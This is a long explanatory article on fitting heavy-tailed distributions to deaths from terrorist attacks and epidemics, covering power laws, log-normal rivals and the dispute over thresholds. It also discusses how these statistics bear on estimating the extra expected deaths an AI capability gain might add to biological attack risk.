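# Heavy-tailed death tolls and expected harm from biological attacks: estimating how much lies in rare large events, and what an AI capability gain adds

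## How a few large events can make up most of the expected harm

Deaths from terrorism and epidemics are spread very unevenly across events. Most deadly terrorist attacks kill a few people, and a small number of attacks cause a large share of the deaths. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and mid-2006, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. The 11 September 2001 attack on New York killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths in the data. Deaths from epidemics are even more uneven. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the influenza of 1918 and HIV/AIDS)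 account for roughly 82% of the deaths.

A biological attack, the deliberate release of something that causes disease, belongs to both families because it begins as an attack and becomes an epidemic if the disease spreads from person to person. There has never been a pandemic-scale attack, meaning here a release that kills at least one million people, so any estimate of the average toll has to come from statistics about other events, from judgement, or from both. This became a practical problem when AI companies started testing whether their models could help somebody carry out such an attack. The tests measure what a model can do, but to decide how much a safeguard is worth, a company or a government also needs some idea of how many deaths that ability would add.

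### Expected harm

Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its death toll. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks, 999 kill five people each and one kills a million.

| Outcome | Attacks | Deaths in each | Deaths in total | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 999 | 5 | 4,995 | 0.5% |
| Pandemic-scale attack | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.5% |
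| All attacks | 1,000 | 1,005 on average | 1,004,995 | 100% |

The expected toll of one attack is 1,005 deaths, though no attack in the table kills close to that number. If ten such attacks happened every year, the expected harm would be about 10,050 deaths a year, but the actual toll would be 50 in 99 years out of 100. Expected harm is an average over possible futures, so it is nearly always wrong as a forecast of the next year's toll.

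The average toll in the table depends almost entirely on the million-death row, which a record of ordinary length is likely to miss. Someone who observed 1,000 of these attacks would have a 37% chance of never seeing one that killed a million people, and would then estimate the average toll at five deaths.

Analysts usually split expected harm into factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies, gives the expected harm of each kind of attack as attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The harm per success is an average over attacks that differ widely in severity (the number of deaths in one event). If most successful attacks are small and a few are enormous, that average depends on how quickly the probability of an attack falls as severity rises.

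### Power laws and the two exponents

Many quantities, such as human height, cluster around a typical value, but others vary far more. Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. A distribution is heavy-tailed when values far above the average are rare but not negligible. The tail is the part that contains the largest values. In a thought experiment by Clauset and colleagues, the heights of Americans keep their current average but have a heavy tail of this sort. Nearly 60,000 Americans would then be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

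The simplest heavy-tailed model is the power law, also called the Pareto distribution. It applies from some smallest size upwards, the floor, because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Above the floor, the chance that an event kills at least x people is

P(at least x deaths) = (x / floor)^(−a)

This chance is the exceedance probability, and a is the tail index. Each time x grows tenfold, the exceedance probability falls by a factor of 10^a, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a floor of 10 deaths and a = 1.4, one event in 25 kills at least 100 people, one in about 630 kills at least 1,000, and one in ten million kills at least a million. Newman shows that the power law is the only distribution for which this factor is the same at every scale, whether x grows from 10 to 100 deaths or from 100,000 to a million. This makes it easy to extend a fitted power law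 past the largest event on record, but real events of that size may not follow it.

Published exponents follow more than one convention. Many papers give the exponent of the density, the relative frequency of events of about size x, instead of the exponent for the chance of an event of at least size x. The density is the rate at which that chance falls as x grows, and differentiating x^(−a) gives a multiple of x^(−(a+1)), so the density exponent, usually written alpha, is the tail index plus 1. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports an alpha of 2.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, so the tail index is 1.4. If the floor is 10 deaths, using 2.4 in the formula above makes the chance of a million-death event 100,000 times too small.

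The density exponent of a power law is easily confused with its tail index, which is one lower. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, by Clauset and Young, was the first power-law fit to terrorism data, and it summarised its result as an exponent "close to two". This was a density exponent, 2.21 for deaths, so the tail index is about 1.2. Physics World's news report on the paper, *Global terrorism follows a power law*, attached the value near two to the probability of a severity of x "or higher", which would make it the tail index. The deadliest 1% of severe attacks account for about 45% of the deaths if the tail index is about 1.2, but only 10% if it is two.

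Cirillo and Taleb use another parameter, the inverse of the tail index, which grows as the tail gets heavier. Their estimate for epidemics is 1.62, so a is about 0.62. Reading 1.62 as a tail index would make the tail for epidemics seem lighter than the one for terrorism, the reverse of what they found.

### The average and the share of the largest events

A power law with a above 1 has a simple average:

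mean = a × floor / (a − 1)

The average toll equals the floor plus the exceedance probability added up over every size above the floor. The second term is floor / (a − 1) under the exceedance formula, so the average grows without limit as a falls towards 1.

The share of all deaths that the deadliest fraction q of events accounts for is

share = q^((a − 1) / a)

Newman derives this result for the share of wealth held by the richest fraction of a population, but the same algebra applies to deaths. An event belongs to the top fraction q if its size is at least floor × q^(−1/a). The share of deaths in events above any size x is (x / floor)^(−(a − 1)). Substituting the first expression for x in the second gives q^((a − 1)/a). The floor cancels out, so for a given q the share depends only on the tail index a.

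| Tail index a | Density exponent | Median toll, floor 10 | Mean toll, floor 10 | Share of deaths in the top 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 5% |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 16 | 35 | 27% |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 19 | 110 | 66% |

The median hardly changes between these rows, so someone who looked only at typical events would struggle to tell the three cases apart, even though the average toll in the last is seven times that in the first. Small errors in the value of a also matter. Changing a from 1.4 to 1.3 raises the share of the top 1% from 27% to 35%, and changing it to 1.5 lowers the share to 22%.

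Events can also be sorted into tenfold bands, 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000 and so on. Events in each band are ten times deadlier than those in the band below and rarer by a factor of 10^a. At a = 3, each band therefore contributes 1% as many deaths as the band below it, and the large events can be ignored. At a = 1.4 each band contributes 40% as many, and at a = 1.1 about 79%.

At a = 1 the two effects cancel, and every band contributes the same number of deaths. Below 1, each band contributes more than the one beneath it. The total then has no limit unless something caps the size of events, and the formula for the mean no longer applies. The world's population caps death tolls, and how to handle that cap is part of calculating expected deaths. Any actual list of events still has an average, but Newman explains that it is no guide to the next list's average, because it depends on whether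 the list happens to include a giant event. The largest event's size grows as the list gets longer, and when a is below 1 it grows faster than the number of events.

### The log-normal alternative

A power law is only one way to describe very uneven data. The usual rival is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows the familiar bell curve. Clauset and Woodard write its density as proportional to

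(1 / x) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ sets the centre of the bell and σ its width, both on the logarithmic scale. On a chart with logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line and a log-normal bends downwards. How fast it bends depends on σ: each tenfold rise in size adds 2.3 / σ² to the local density exponent. When σ is large the bend is so gentle that over two or three tenfold bands the curve passes for a straight line.

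Suppose that at 100 deaths, a log-normal density with σ = 3 has the same height and slope as a power-law density with exponent 2.4. At 1,000 deaths the log-normal density is only about a quarter lower, a gap that would be hard to detect with a handful of events of that size. At a million deaths it is less than a hundredth of the power law's. The log-normal also has a finite mean for any parameter values, so the problem at a = 1 does not arise.

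The terrorism record does not settle whether death tolls follow a power law or a log-normal distribution. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance that any one deadly attack kills at least as many people as the New York attack did. They obtained 2.7 in 100,000 with a power law and 0.9 in 100,000 with a log-normal, and their statistical test did not clearly favor either one. That threefold difference at about 3,000 deaths is tolerable for many purposes, but the difference is likely to be larger at a million deaths.

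### The argument and its steps

The case for worrying about AI and biological attacks does not depend on any of this in its simplest form. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to cause one, and adds that AI assistants could multiply that number by orders of magnitude. Heavy tails enter when someone asks how much this matters next to ordinary terrorism. The fuller argument then consists of four claims:

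1. Deaths in terrorist attacks are heavy-tailed.
2. Deaths in epidemics are more heavy-tailed still.
3. The expected harm from biological attacks therefore sits mostly in rare large events.
4. A small gain in the chance of a pandemic-scale attack, of the kind AI might bring, therefore matters far more than its size suggests.

Claims about the shape of past death tolls are statistical, so researchers can test them against lists of events and argue over the floor, the curve and the reliability of old counts. The results also depend partly on an assumption, because the standard fit treats every event as an independent draw from one unchanging process. Clauset and Woodard rely on this assumption but call it unlikely to hold over the long term, since technology and politics change.

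Given a tail index, the share formula gives the concentration of deaths, but extending the data on recorded attacks or natural epidemics to a kind of event that appears in neither dataset takes judgement. The choice of dataset makes a large difference. Among attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, a tail index of 1.4 implies that about one in 16,000 kills at least a million. Of the 72 epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb list, all above the same 1,000-death mark, 18 reached a million deaths. Their list surely misses many small outbreaks, so the true proportion is lower than one in four, but no plausible correction brings it near one in 16,000. A deliberate release that became an epidemic would presumably behave like the natural ones. Neither dataset contains the crossing probability, which is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic instead of failing or staying local.

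In the table of 1,000 attacks, raising the chance of the million-death outcome from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 adds about 1,000 expected deaths per attack. Ordinary attacks would each have to kill about 1,000 more people to add as much. This effect is easy to overstate, because a heavy tail does not magnify a proportional gain. Doubling the chance of the million-death outcome doubles the expected harm from it, as it would for any other outcome. But because an increase of only a tenth of a percentage point adds so many expected deaths, the rare outcome is the one whose probability is worth watching.

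Statistics on past attacks can't show whether AI brings such a gain, or how large it would be. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity. It judges that as AI capabilities spread, a higher success rate is highly likely, but greater severity is only a realistic possibility. These ratings describe how likely each factor is to rise, not by how much. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

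Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much AI could add to expected deaths from attacks by individuals or very small groups, and stressed that the numbers rest heavily on subjective judgement. In the scenario where AI gives substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, the yearly chance of an attack that becomes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The central estimate of deaths from such an epidemic stays at 2.5 million. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (These are the middle results of simulations that vary the inputs, so they need not equal the probability multiplied by 2.5 million.) The whole increase comes from the probability, which rises by less than one percentage point but about sevenfold, as expected deaths do. Someone who accepted the sevenfold gain but thought the starting chance was a hundred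 times lower would estimate 120 extra deaths a year instead of 12,000.

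## Fitting the tail of deaths in terrorist attacks

The estimated tail index of 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks depends on which attacks are counted, where the tail is taken to begin, which curve is fitted and how the uncertainty is measured. Statisticians argue most about where the tail begins. The estimated chance of at least one attack as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York (9/11) ranges from about one in three over 40 years to almost zero, depending on that choice and on the curve.

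### What counts as one attack

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch took their data from the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT), which had merged several lists, two of them from the American research institute RAND, into what is usually called the RAND-MIPT database. In it, terrorism means a violent act intended to create fear for political purposes, and each entry covers an attack on one target in one city on one day. By that rule the attacks of 11 September 2001 were three events, in New York, Washington and Shanksville, Pennsylvania, and the 2,749 deaths used in the fits are from New York alone. A rule that merged several strikes into one event would change the tail by leaving fewer but larger events. Schoenberg (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, compares the difficulty of defining an event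 with that of deciding where one earthquake ends and the next begins. He adds that people with different politics could file the same killing under terrorism, battle or war. His comment is one of six on Clauset and Woodard's paper that the *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed under that title.

The main alternative to RAND-MIPT is the Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland, which defines terrorism more broadly. It lists 38,255 deadly attacks for 1970–2007, compared with 13,274 in RAND-MIPT for 1968–2007. Its second-largest event is the killing of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, which RAND-MIPT leaves out.

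Both databases mostly cover attacks that took place. Gill (2013), in another *Discussion*, objects that groups also cancel or alter attacks, and that governments sometimes have reasons not to report the ones they stop. Clauset and Woodard accept this and interpret their results as probabilities given the period's prevention efforts. These omissions affect estimates of how often people attempt attacks more than estimates of the tail's shape, since few attacks that killed ten or more people can have escaped notice.

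### Finding the floor and the exponent

For decades, researchers usually estimated a power-law exponent by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warned that this method can give substantially wrong exponents and does not show whether the data follow a power law at all. Their replacement is now standard, and the terrorism papers use it.

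To choose the floor, the analyst tests each candidate. For each one, the analyst discards all smaller events, fits a power law to the rest, and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed shares of events up to each size. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The analyst keeps the floor with the smallest distance and, if two floors tie, takes the lower one. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) explains that a floor set too low includes events that do not follow a power law, and one set too high leaves so few events that chance alone produces a large gap.

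The fit at each floor uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed death tolls most probable. For n events above the floor the answer is a short formula:

a = n / (sum of ln(x / floor) over the n events)

For example, if five attacks killed 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60 people and the floor is 10, the logarithms of each death toll divided by the floor add up to 3.07, so a is 5 / 3.07, or about 1.6. The formula treats deaths as a continuous quantity. Clauset and Woodard used a version for whole numbers, but found that with a floor of 10 the choice between the two versions changes their estimates by a few percent at most.

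Because of the logarithm, the largest events have little influence on the exponent. RAND-MIPT has 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, and at a = 1.4 the logarithms must add up to about 710. Adding 9/11 raises the sum by 5.6 and moves a from 1.40 to 1.39. About nine-tenths of the 994 attacks killed between 10 and 50 people, so the exponent mostly describes attacks of that size, and the curve extends their pattern to attacks that kill thousands. Much of the later criticism starts from this fact.

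Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimated a floor of 12 deaths, which left 547 of their 9,101 deadly attacks in the tail. Their estimate of the density exponent was 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. Clauset and Woodard used more attacks and estimated a floor of 10 and an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1.

### Testing the curve against its rivals

The formula returns an exponent for any data, so the next step is to test whether a power law could plausibly have produced these numbers. The test draws many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, repeats the whole fit on each, and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each dataset and its own fitted curve. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger distance than the real data. Researchers usually reject the power law when p is below 0.1. For RAND-MIPT, p is 0.40, so the test does not reject it.

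Passing this test is weak evidence for a power law, because other curves may pass it too. The test can also wrongly reject a power law, as *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) reports from simulated data, so failing it is not decisive. The power law failed the test when Clauset and Woodard repeated their fit on the Global Terrorism Database, with a best floor of 39 deaths, a density exponent of 2.91 and p below 0.1. They attributed the failure to reporters rounding tolls to numbers such as 100 or 200, which makes those tolls more common than a power law predicts. This explanation is reasonable, since *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) cites earlier work showing that rounded tolls worsen the measured fit but leave the exponent roughly right.

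To compare the power law with another curve, the analyst calculates how probable the data are under each and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A test then gives the chance that a ratio of that size arises when neither curve is better. Clauset and Woodard tried two rivals. One was the log-normal. The other was the stretched exponential, in which the density is proportional to

x^(β − 1) × exp(−λ x^β)

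and which has a heavy tail when β is below 1. The ratio came out at −0.278 for the log-normal, a negligible lean towards the log-normal, with p = 0.78. For the stretched exponential it was 0.772, a slight lean towards the power law, with p = 0.44, so that comparison is a tie as well. In 2007 Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had "convincingly" rejected the log-normal. By 2013, with the curves compared only above the floor, that rejection was gone.

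Expected counts make the tie easier to understand. The next table compares the fitted power law with a log-normal that has the same average logarithm above ten deaths and roughly reproduces Clauset and Woodard's published chance of a 9/11-sized attack. The expected counts are calculated from these two curves for 994 attacks. The recorded counts above 50 and 100 deaths come from the *Discussion* in Reich and Porter (2013).

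| Deaths, at least | Power law | Log-normal | Recorded, without 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 104 | 102 | 102 |
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 33 |
| 500 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2,749 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00008 | 0 |

The curves are practically the same up to 100 deaths, where nearly all the data lie. The deadliest attack after 9/11 was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. A toll of 2,749 is only five and a half times that, so the curves have had little room to separate. They differ threefold at 2,749 deaths, sixfold at 10,000 and more than thirtyfold at 100,000.

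The 500-death row is weak evidence that the real tail falls off faster than a power law. Excluding 9/11, the power law would produce one such attack or none about 8% of the time. Including 9/11 raises the count to two, and the power law would produce two or fewer about 22% of the time. These probabilities are too high to reject the power law, but a log-normal fits the counts better.

### The chance of an attack as large as 9/11

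Clauset and Woodard tested whether 9/11 was an outlier, an event so unlike the others that it needs a separate explanation. They removed it from the data and estimated from the remaining attacks how likely an event that large was. In a rough version of this calculation, with a floor of 10 deaths and a tail index of 1.4, the chance that a tail event kills at least 2,749 people is 274.9^(−1.4), or about 0.00038. Among 994 such events, the expected number of attacks this large is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), about 32%.

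The same calculation with the floor at one death gives only 18%. A power law starting there implies that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, but the true figure is 7.5%.

The rough answer treats the exponent as exactly known, so Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap to allow for error. They drew a new list of the same length at random from the recorded death tolls, with repeats allowed, refitted the tail, and calculated the chance of a 9/11-sized attack. They did this 10,000 times. The average chance was 30% with the floor fixed at ten deaths and 35% when they re-estimated the floor for each list. The stretched exponential gave 19% and the log-normal 11%, so their range for 1968–2007 was 11–35%. They had decided to call the event unlikely only if its chance was below 1%, so they concluded that 9/11 was not an outlier.

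In tests on artificial data with a known answer, the average estimate was only a few percent off once a sample had about 100 events. The margins of error are less trustworthy. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in their *Discussion*, ran the same computer code on samples from three known distributions, once with the floor given and once with the code choosing it. The 90% confidence intervals for the chance of a catastrophic attack should contain the true value in 90% of experiments. They roughly did in four of the six set-ups, but in the other two they contained it 64% and 71% of the time.

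White (2013) notes in his *Discussion* that a probability of 11–35% over 40 years comes to around one in 100,000 on any given day. Both figures describe the same risk, but people hear the larger one as close to certainty and the smaller one as close to impossible.

### Weapons, countries and pooled conflicts

A global list mixes very different attacks, so Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted the data for each weapon type separately, counting deaths and injuries together. Clauset and Woodard later estimated, for each weapon type, the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more people between 1968 and 2007.

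| Weapon | Attacks with casualties, 1968–2006 | Floor (casualties) | Tail index | Chance of a 9/11-sized toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 49 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 5 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Knives | 254 | 3 | 1.6 | 1% |
| Fire | 133 | 2 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 5 | 1.2 | 6% |

The chemical and biological row has by far the heaviest tail, but it is weak evidence that such attacks are a class apart, because it rests on only 19 events. Of their roughly 5,200 casualties, 5,012 come from the Tokyo subway attack, a count that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch themselves call erroneously high. Even if every count is right, the tail index of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.2, and the counts are of casualties, not deaths. Clauset and Woodard's 2% is low because attacks of this kind have been so rare at all sizes that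 their rarity outweighs the heavy tail.

Explosive attacks with 1 to 48 casualties do not follow the power law. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch could not remove this bend in the distribution by separating out suicide bombings, targets or regions. Changes over time explain part of the bend, since the floor, the casualty count at which the power law begins, was between 2 and 20 in each of the first three decades and 49 in the last.

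Pooling also explains some of the movement in the global exponent. The RAND-MIPT compilers recorded mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, until they added domestic attacks in 1998. The density exponent for two-year windows was around 2 before the change and around 2.5 after it. On international attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of about 1.9 and a 48% chance of a 9/11-sized event. The estimated exponent therefore depends partly on which attacks the database includes, and a tail index of 1.4 is an average over populations with heavier and lighter tails.

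In their fit for industrialised countries, the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack depended heavily on the floor. It was 3% when the fitting procedure chose the floor and 23% when the floor was fixed at ten deaths.

### The dispute over the floor

Reich and Porter made the most damaging criticism. They refitted the same data with the generalized Pareto distribution, the usual tool for rare extremes such as floods. Above a floor it gives the chance of exceeding x as

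(1 + ξ (x − floor) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, and when ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. The power law is the special case σ = ξ × floor, which the data ruled out at all three floors they reported. Their estimates appear here beside Clauset and Woodard's, and all the fits exclude 9/11.

| Curve | Floor | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack | 90% interval |
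|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | chosen anew each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law | 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalized Pareto | 10 | 9% | 3–18% |
| Generalized Pareto | 50 | 1% | 0–7% |
| Generalized Pareto | 100 | 0% | 0–0.2% |

The last two rows would make 9/11 an outlier. Reich and Porter argue for them by analogy with rainfall. Ordinary thunderstorms produce most heavy rain in the southern United States, but tropical storms produce the extremes, and they argue against estimating one from data on the other. RAND-MIPT has 853 attacks with more than ten deaths, and Reich and Porter ask whether all of these are comparable to 9/11.

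Mohler (2013), in his *Discussion*, traced the method's weakness to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Far out in the tail, the cumulative shares of events in the data and on the fitted curve are both close to 100%, so the gap between them is small however badly the curve fits. The method can therefore choose a floor that suits attacks with 20 deaths over one that suits attacks with 200. He showed this on explosives, where the power law fits the 40 to 50 deadliest attacks poorly. When he let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing fell from 37% to about 4%. His test favoured the changing exponent only at p = 0.07, and he admits that 40 or 50 events may be too few. Another of his checks is more convincing. If deaths followed a power law with an exponent of 2.4, the largest of 994 attacks would have a 1% chance of killing at least 37,000 people, and it is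 hard to see how an attack with knives or guns could kill that many.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, defended the simple curve for two reasons. First, raising the floor discards data, so a flexible curve with a high floor can end up fitting the noise in a few dozen events. At a floor of 100, only 33 attacks remain, and the 90% interval for ξ runs from −0.45 to 0.25, which includes both a hard ceiling and a fairly heavy tail. Second, the power law is the only candidate with published mechanisms that would produce it. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed one in which longer planning makes an attack deadlier but gives the authorities more time to stop it. If each extra month doubles the toll and halves the chance that the attack goes ahead, each doubling of the toll halves the frequency, which is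 a power law with a tail index of 1. They also checked a simpler explanation, that tolls follow the sizes of the cities attacked, and found a correlation of only about 0.2.

The mechanism gives the power law some support, but less than the rejoinder claims. It shows how a power law could arise, not that it continues past 500 deaths, and Clauset, Young and Gleditsch themselves allowed for a finite limit set by the choice of weapon or target. The argument about overfitting is stronger, because Reich and Porter concede that their results change far more with the floor than the power law's do.

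The 0% in the last row comes from leaving out 9/11, which was far deadlier than any other attack in the data. Leaving it out is right for asking whether the other attacks foreshadowed 9/11, but it would be wrong for a forecast, and Clauset and Woodard put 9/11 back into the data before making theirs.

Later work has not settled how to choose the floor. *Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a widely used software package, agrees that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is insensitive at the extremes, but reports that a more sensitive measure can discard too much data for a good fit. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) summarises theoretical results that, contrary to the critics, the method tends to set the floor higher than is best, and that its exponents have larger errors than a well-chosen floor would give. Cui and colleagues found that the method set floors too low when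 their data came from a generalized Pareto distribution. Which error applies to terrorism depends on the true shape of the tail, which is disputed.

### Attacks that cluster and a world that changes

Nobody in the discussion believed that attacks are literally independent draws from one unchanging process. Attacks cluster over weeks and months, partly because one attack makes others more likely and partly because wars and political crises raise the rate everywhere. The RAND-MIPT database records 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, a twentyfold rise largely from Iraq and Afghanistan.

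Bursts of attacks would distort the historical estimate only if their timing were linked to severity, because Clauset and Woodard held the number of attacks fixed at the recorded total. It is somewhat reassuring that the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people averaged about 8% over 1998–2007, and about 7% with Iraq and Afghanistan left out. Still, Schoenberg cautions that the tolls could follow a power law closely whether or not the attacks are independent, so a good fit is no evidence of independence.

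Change over decades is the more serious objection. Gill points out that a single distribution has to ignore changes such as the decline of home-grown terrorism in Western Europe and its appearance in the former Soviet bloc. The bootstrap tends to pick a floor either around 9 or 10 deaths or around 4 or 5, which he takes as a sign of two or more eras in the data. Clauset and Woodard attribute this split to a slight curve in the data that may come from pooling different kinds of local conflict. The two explanations can both be true. Either way, the choice of floor matters because the lower floors come with an exponent of 2.21, which means a noticeably heavier tail.

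White uses assassinations of American presidents to show how forecasts based on history can go wrong. In 1864 no president had ever been assassinated, so the record implied none in the next 40 years, but three were. Projecting those 40 years forward from 1902 would have given five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

Newer studies fit narrower sets of data than the global record. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) grouped attacks in the Global Terrorism Database for 2002–14 by the nearest city and reported that deaths per attack still follow a power law, though its main subject is the time between attacks. The 2026 study of Yemen and Syria fits battle events as well as terrorism. It treats the exponent as changing during a war, and interprets a marked drop as a warning that fighters are merging into larger units and that big coordinated attacks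 are becoming more likely. If that is right, a single exponent for 40 years of world terrorism hides changes that a forecaster would want to see.

### How the forecast for 2012–2021 turned out

Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths in 2012–2021, assuming that the distribution of severity would stay the same and only the number of attacks would vary.

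| Deadly attacks a year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ("optimistic") | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 ("status quo") | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 ("pessimistic") | 94% | 82% | 64% |

Mohler noticed that the number of attacks matters more to the forecast than the choice of curve. His model, in which attacks come in bursts, was fitted to the Global Terrorism Database and predicted between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths over the decade. The status quo scenario implies about 1,650, so he judged it the most likely.

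No attack in those ten years killed as many as 2,749 people. The deadliest single attacks were massacres by armed groups that held territory. In June 2014 Islamic State murdered between about 1,100 and 1,700 captured recruits from Camp Speicher, near Tikrit in Iraq. Estimates of the deaths in Boko Haram's assault on the Nigerian town of Baga in January 2015 range from 150 to 2,000. Physics World had reported in 2005 that Clauset and Young's first results pointed to another attack on the scale of 9/11 within seven years, but that period also passed without one.

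How surprising the outcome is depends on how many deadly attacks there were. The forecast relied on RAND's rules for counting attacks, but RAND's list stops in 2009. The Global Terrorism Database has several thousand deadly attacks in most years of the decade, but its rules are looser, and no fixed ratio converts one count into the other because RAND's coverage changed in 1998. At 5,000 deadly attacks a year, the rates implied by Clauset and Woodard's table give a 79% chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the decade with the power law and 41% with the log-normal. Their separate fit to the Global Terrorism Database gave 53% for 38,255 attacks, which implies about 63% for 50,000.

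The decade without such an attack is therefore mildly surprising under the power law. It is 1.5 times as probable under the log-normal as under the power law if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 2.7 times at 5,000, and about six times at 10,000. In the middle case, someone who began with even odds on the two curves would end up about 73% in favour of the log-normal. That is a modest shift from a single observation, and one large attack late in 2021 would have reversed it. The missing 500-death attacks in the older data also favour the log-normal.

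The size of the deadliest attack since then depends heavily on how an event is defined. The Hamas-led assault on Israel on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. Counted as one event, it is among the largest terrorist attacks on record. Under the RAND-MIPT rule of one target, one city and one day, it would be split into dozens of entries. The largest would be the attack on a music festival, which killed more than 360 people, fewer than the Sinjar bombing of 2007.

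## Fitting the tail of deaths in epidemics, and the dispute over its shape

The tail for epidemics is much heavier than that for terrorist attacks, and there is much less evidence for its shape. The tail index of 1.4 for terrorism comes from nearly a thousand attacks, while Cirillo and Taleb's index of about 0.62 for epidemics comes from 25 events, some of them ancient. Their main critic disputes that the data can establish an index below 1, which would imply an infinite average toll, but he agrees that the risk is enormous.

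### What goes into a list of epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb's 1,000-death minimum excludes Middle East Respiratory Syndrome, which killed 858 people. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) traces most of the entries in their dataset to a Wikipedia list. For about three-quarters of the entries, the sources give a single number. For the rest, Cirillo and Taleb used the midpoint of a range, which is very wide for the largest epidemics: 25 to 100 million for the Plague of Justinian, 75 to 200 million for the Black Death, and 17 to 100 million for the influenza of 1918. Four tolls are exactly one million. At least one entry looks wrong, since the fifth cholera pandemic (1881–1896) has 9,000 deaths, while the fourth has 600,000 and the sixth has 800,000.

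The list also has large gaps. Between 737 and 1485 the only entry is the Black Death, but after 2000 there is roughly one epidemic every two years. Corral attributes most of this difference to missing records. Only two of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths fall in the first half of the list, which ends in 1813. Larger epidemics are also missing, including ten that Corral found in a single Spanish source, each of which killed more than 10,000 people between 1283 and 1800.

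Deciding what counts as one epidemic is as difficult as deciding what counts as one attack. Cirillo and Taleb count the seventeenth-century plagues of Seville, Naples, London and Vienna separately, but treat the third plague pandemic (1855–1960) as one event. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues merge outbreaks of the same disease that overlap in time, so several European plagues become one.

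Another problem is that the list includes unfinished epidemics. It counts 133,500 deaths from COVID-19, the toll in April 2020. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which would make COVID-19 the sixth-deadliest of the 72 epidemics.

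The average depends most on whether we count deaths or shares of the world population. If the midpoint estimate is right, the Black Death killed about 35% of humanity, and the same share today would be 2.7 billion people. Cirillo and Taleb list tolls both ways, and the last two rows below give the totals.

| | Deaths | Same share of the 2020 population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 137.5 million | 2.7 billion |
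| Plague of Justinian | 62.5 million | 2.2 billion |
| Influenza of 1918 | 58.5 million | 194 million |
| HIV/AIDS | 30 million | 62 million |
| All 72 epidemics | 351 million | 6.1 billion |
| Average per year since 429 BC | 140,000 | 2.5 million |

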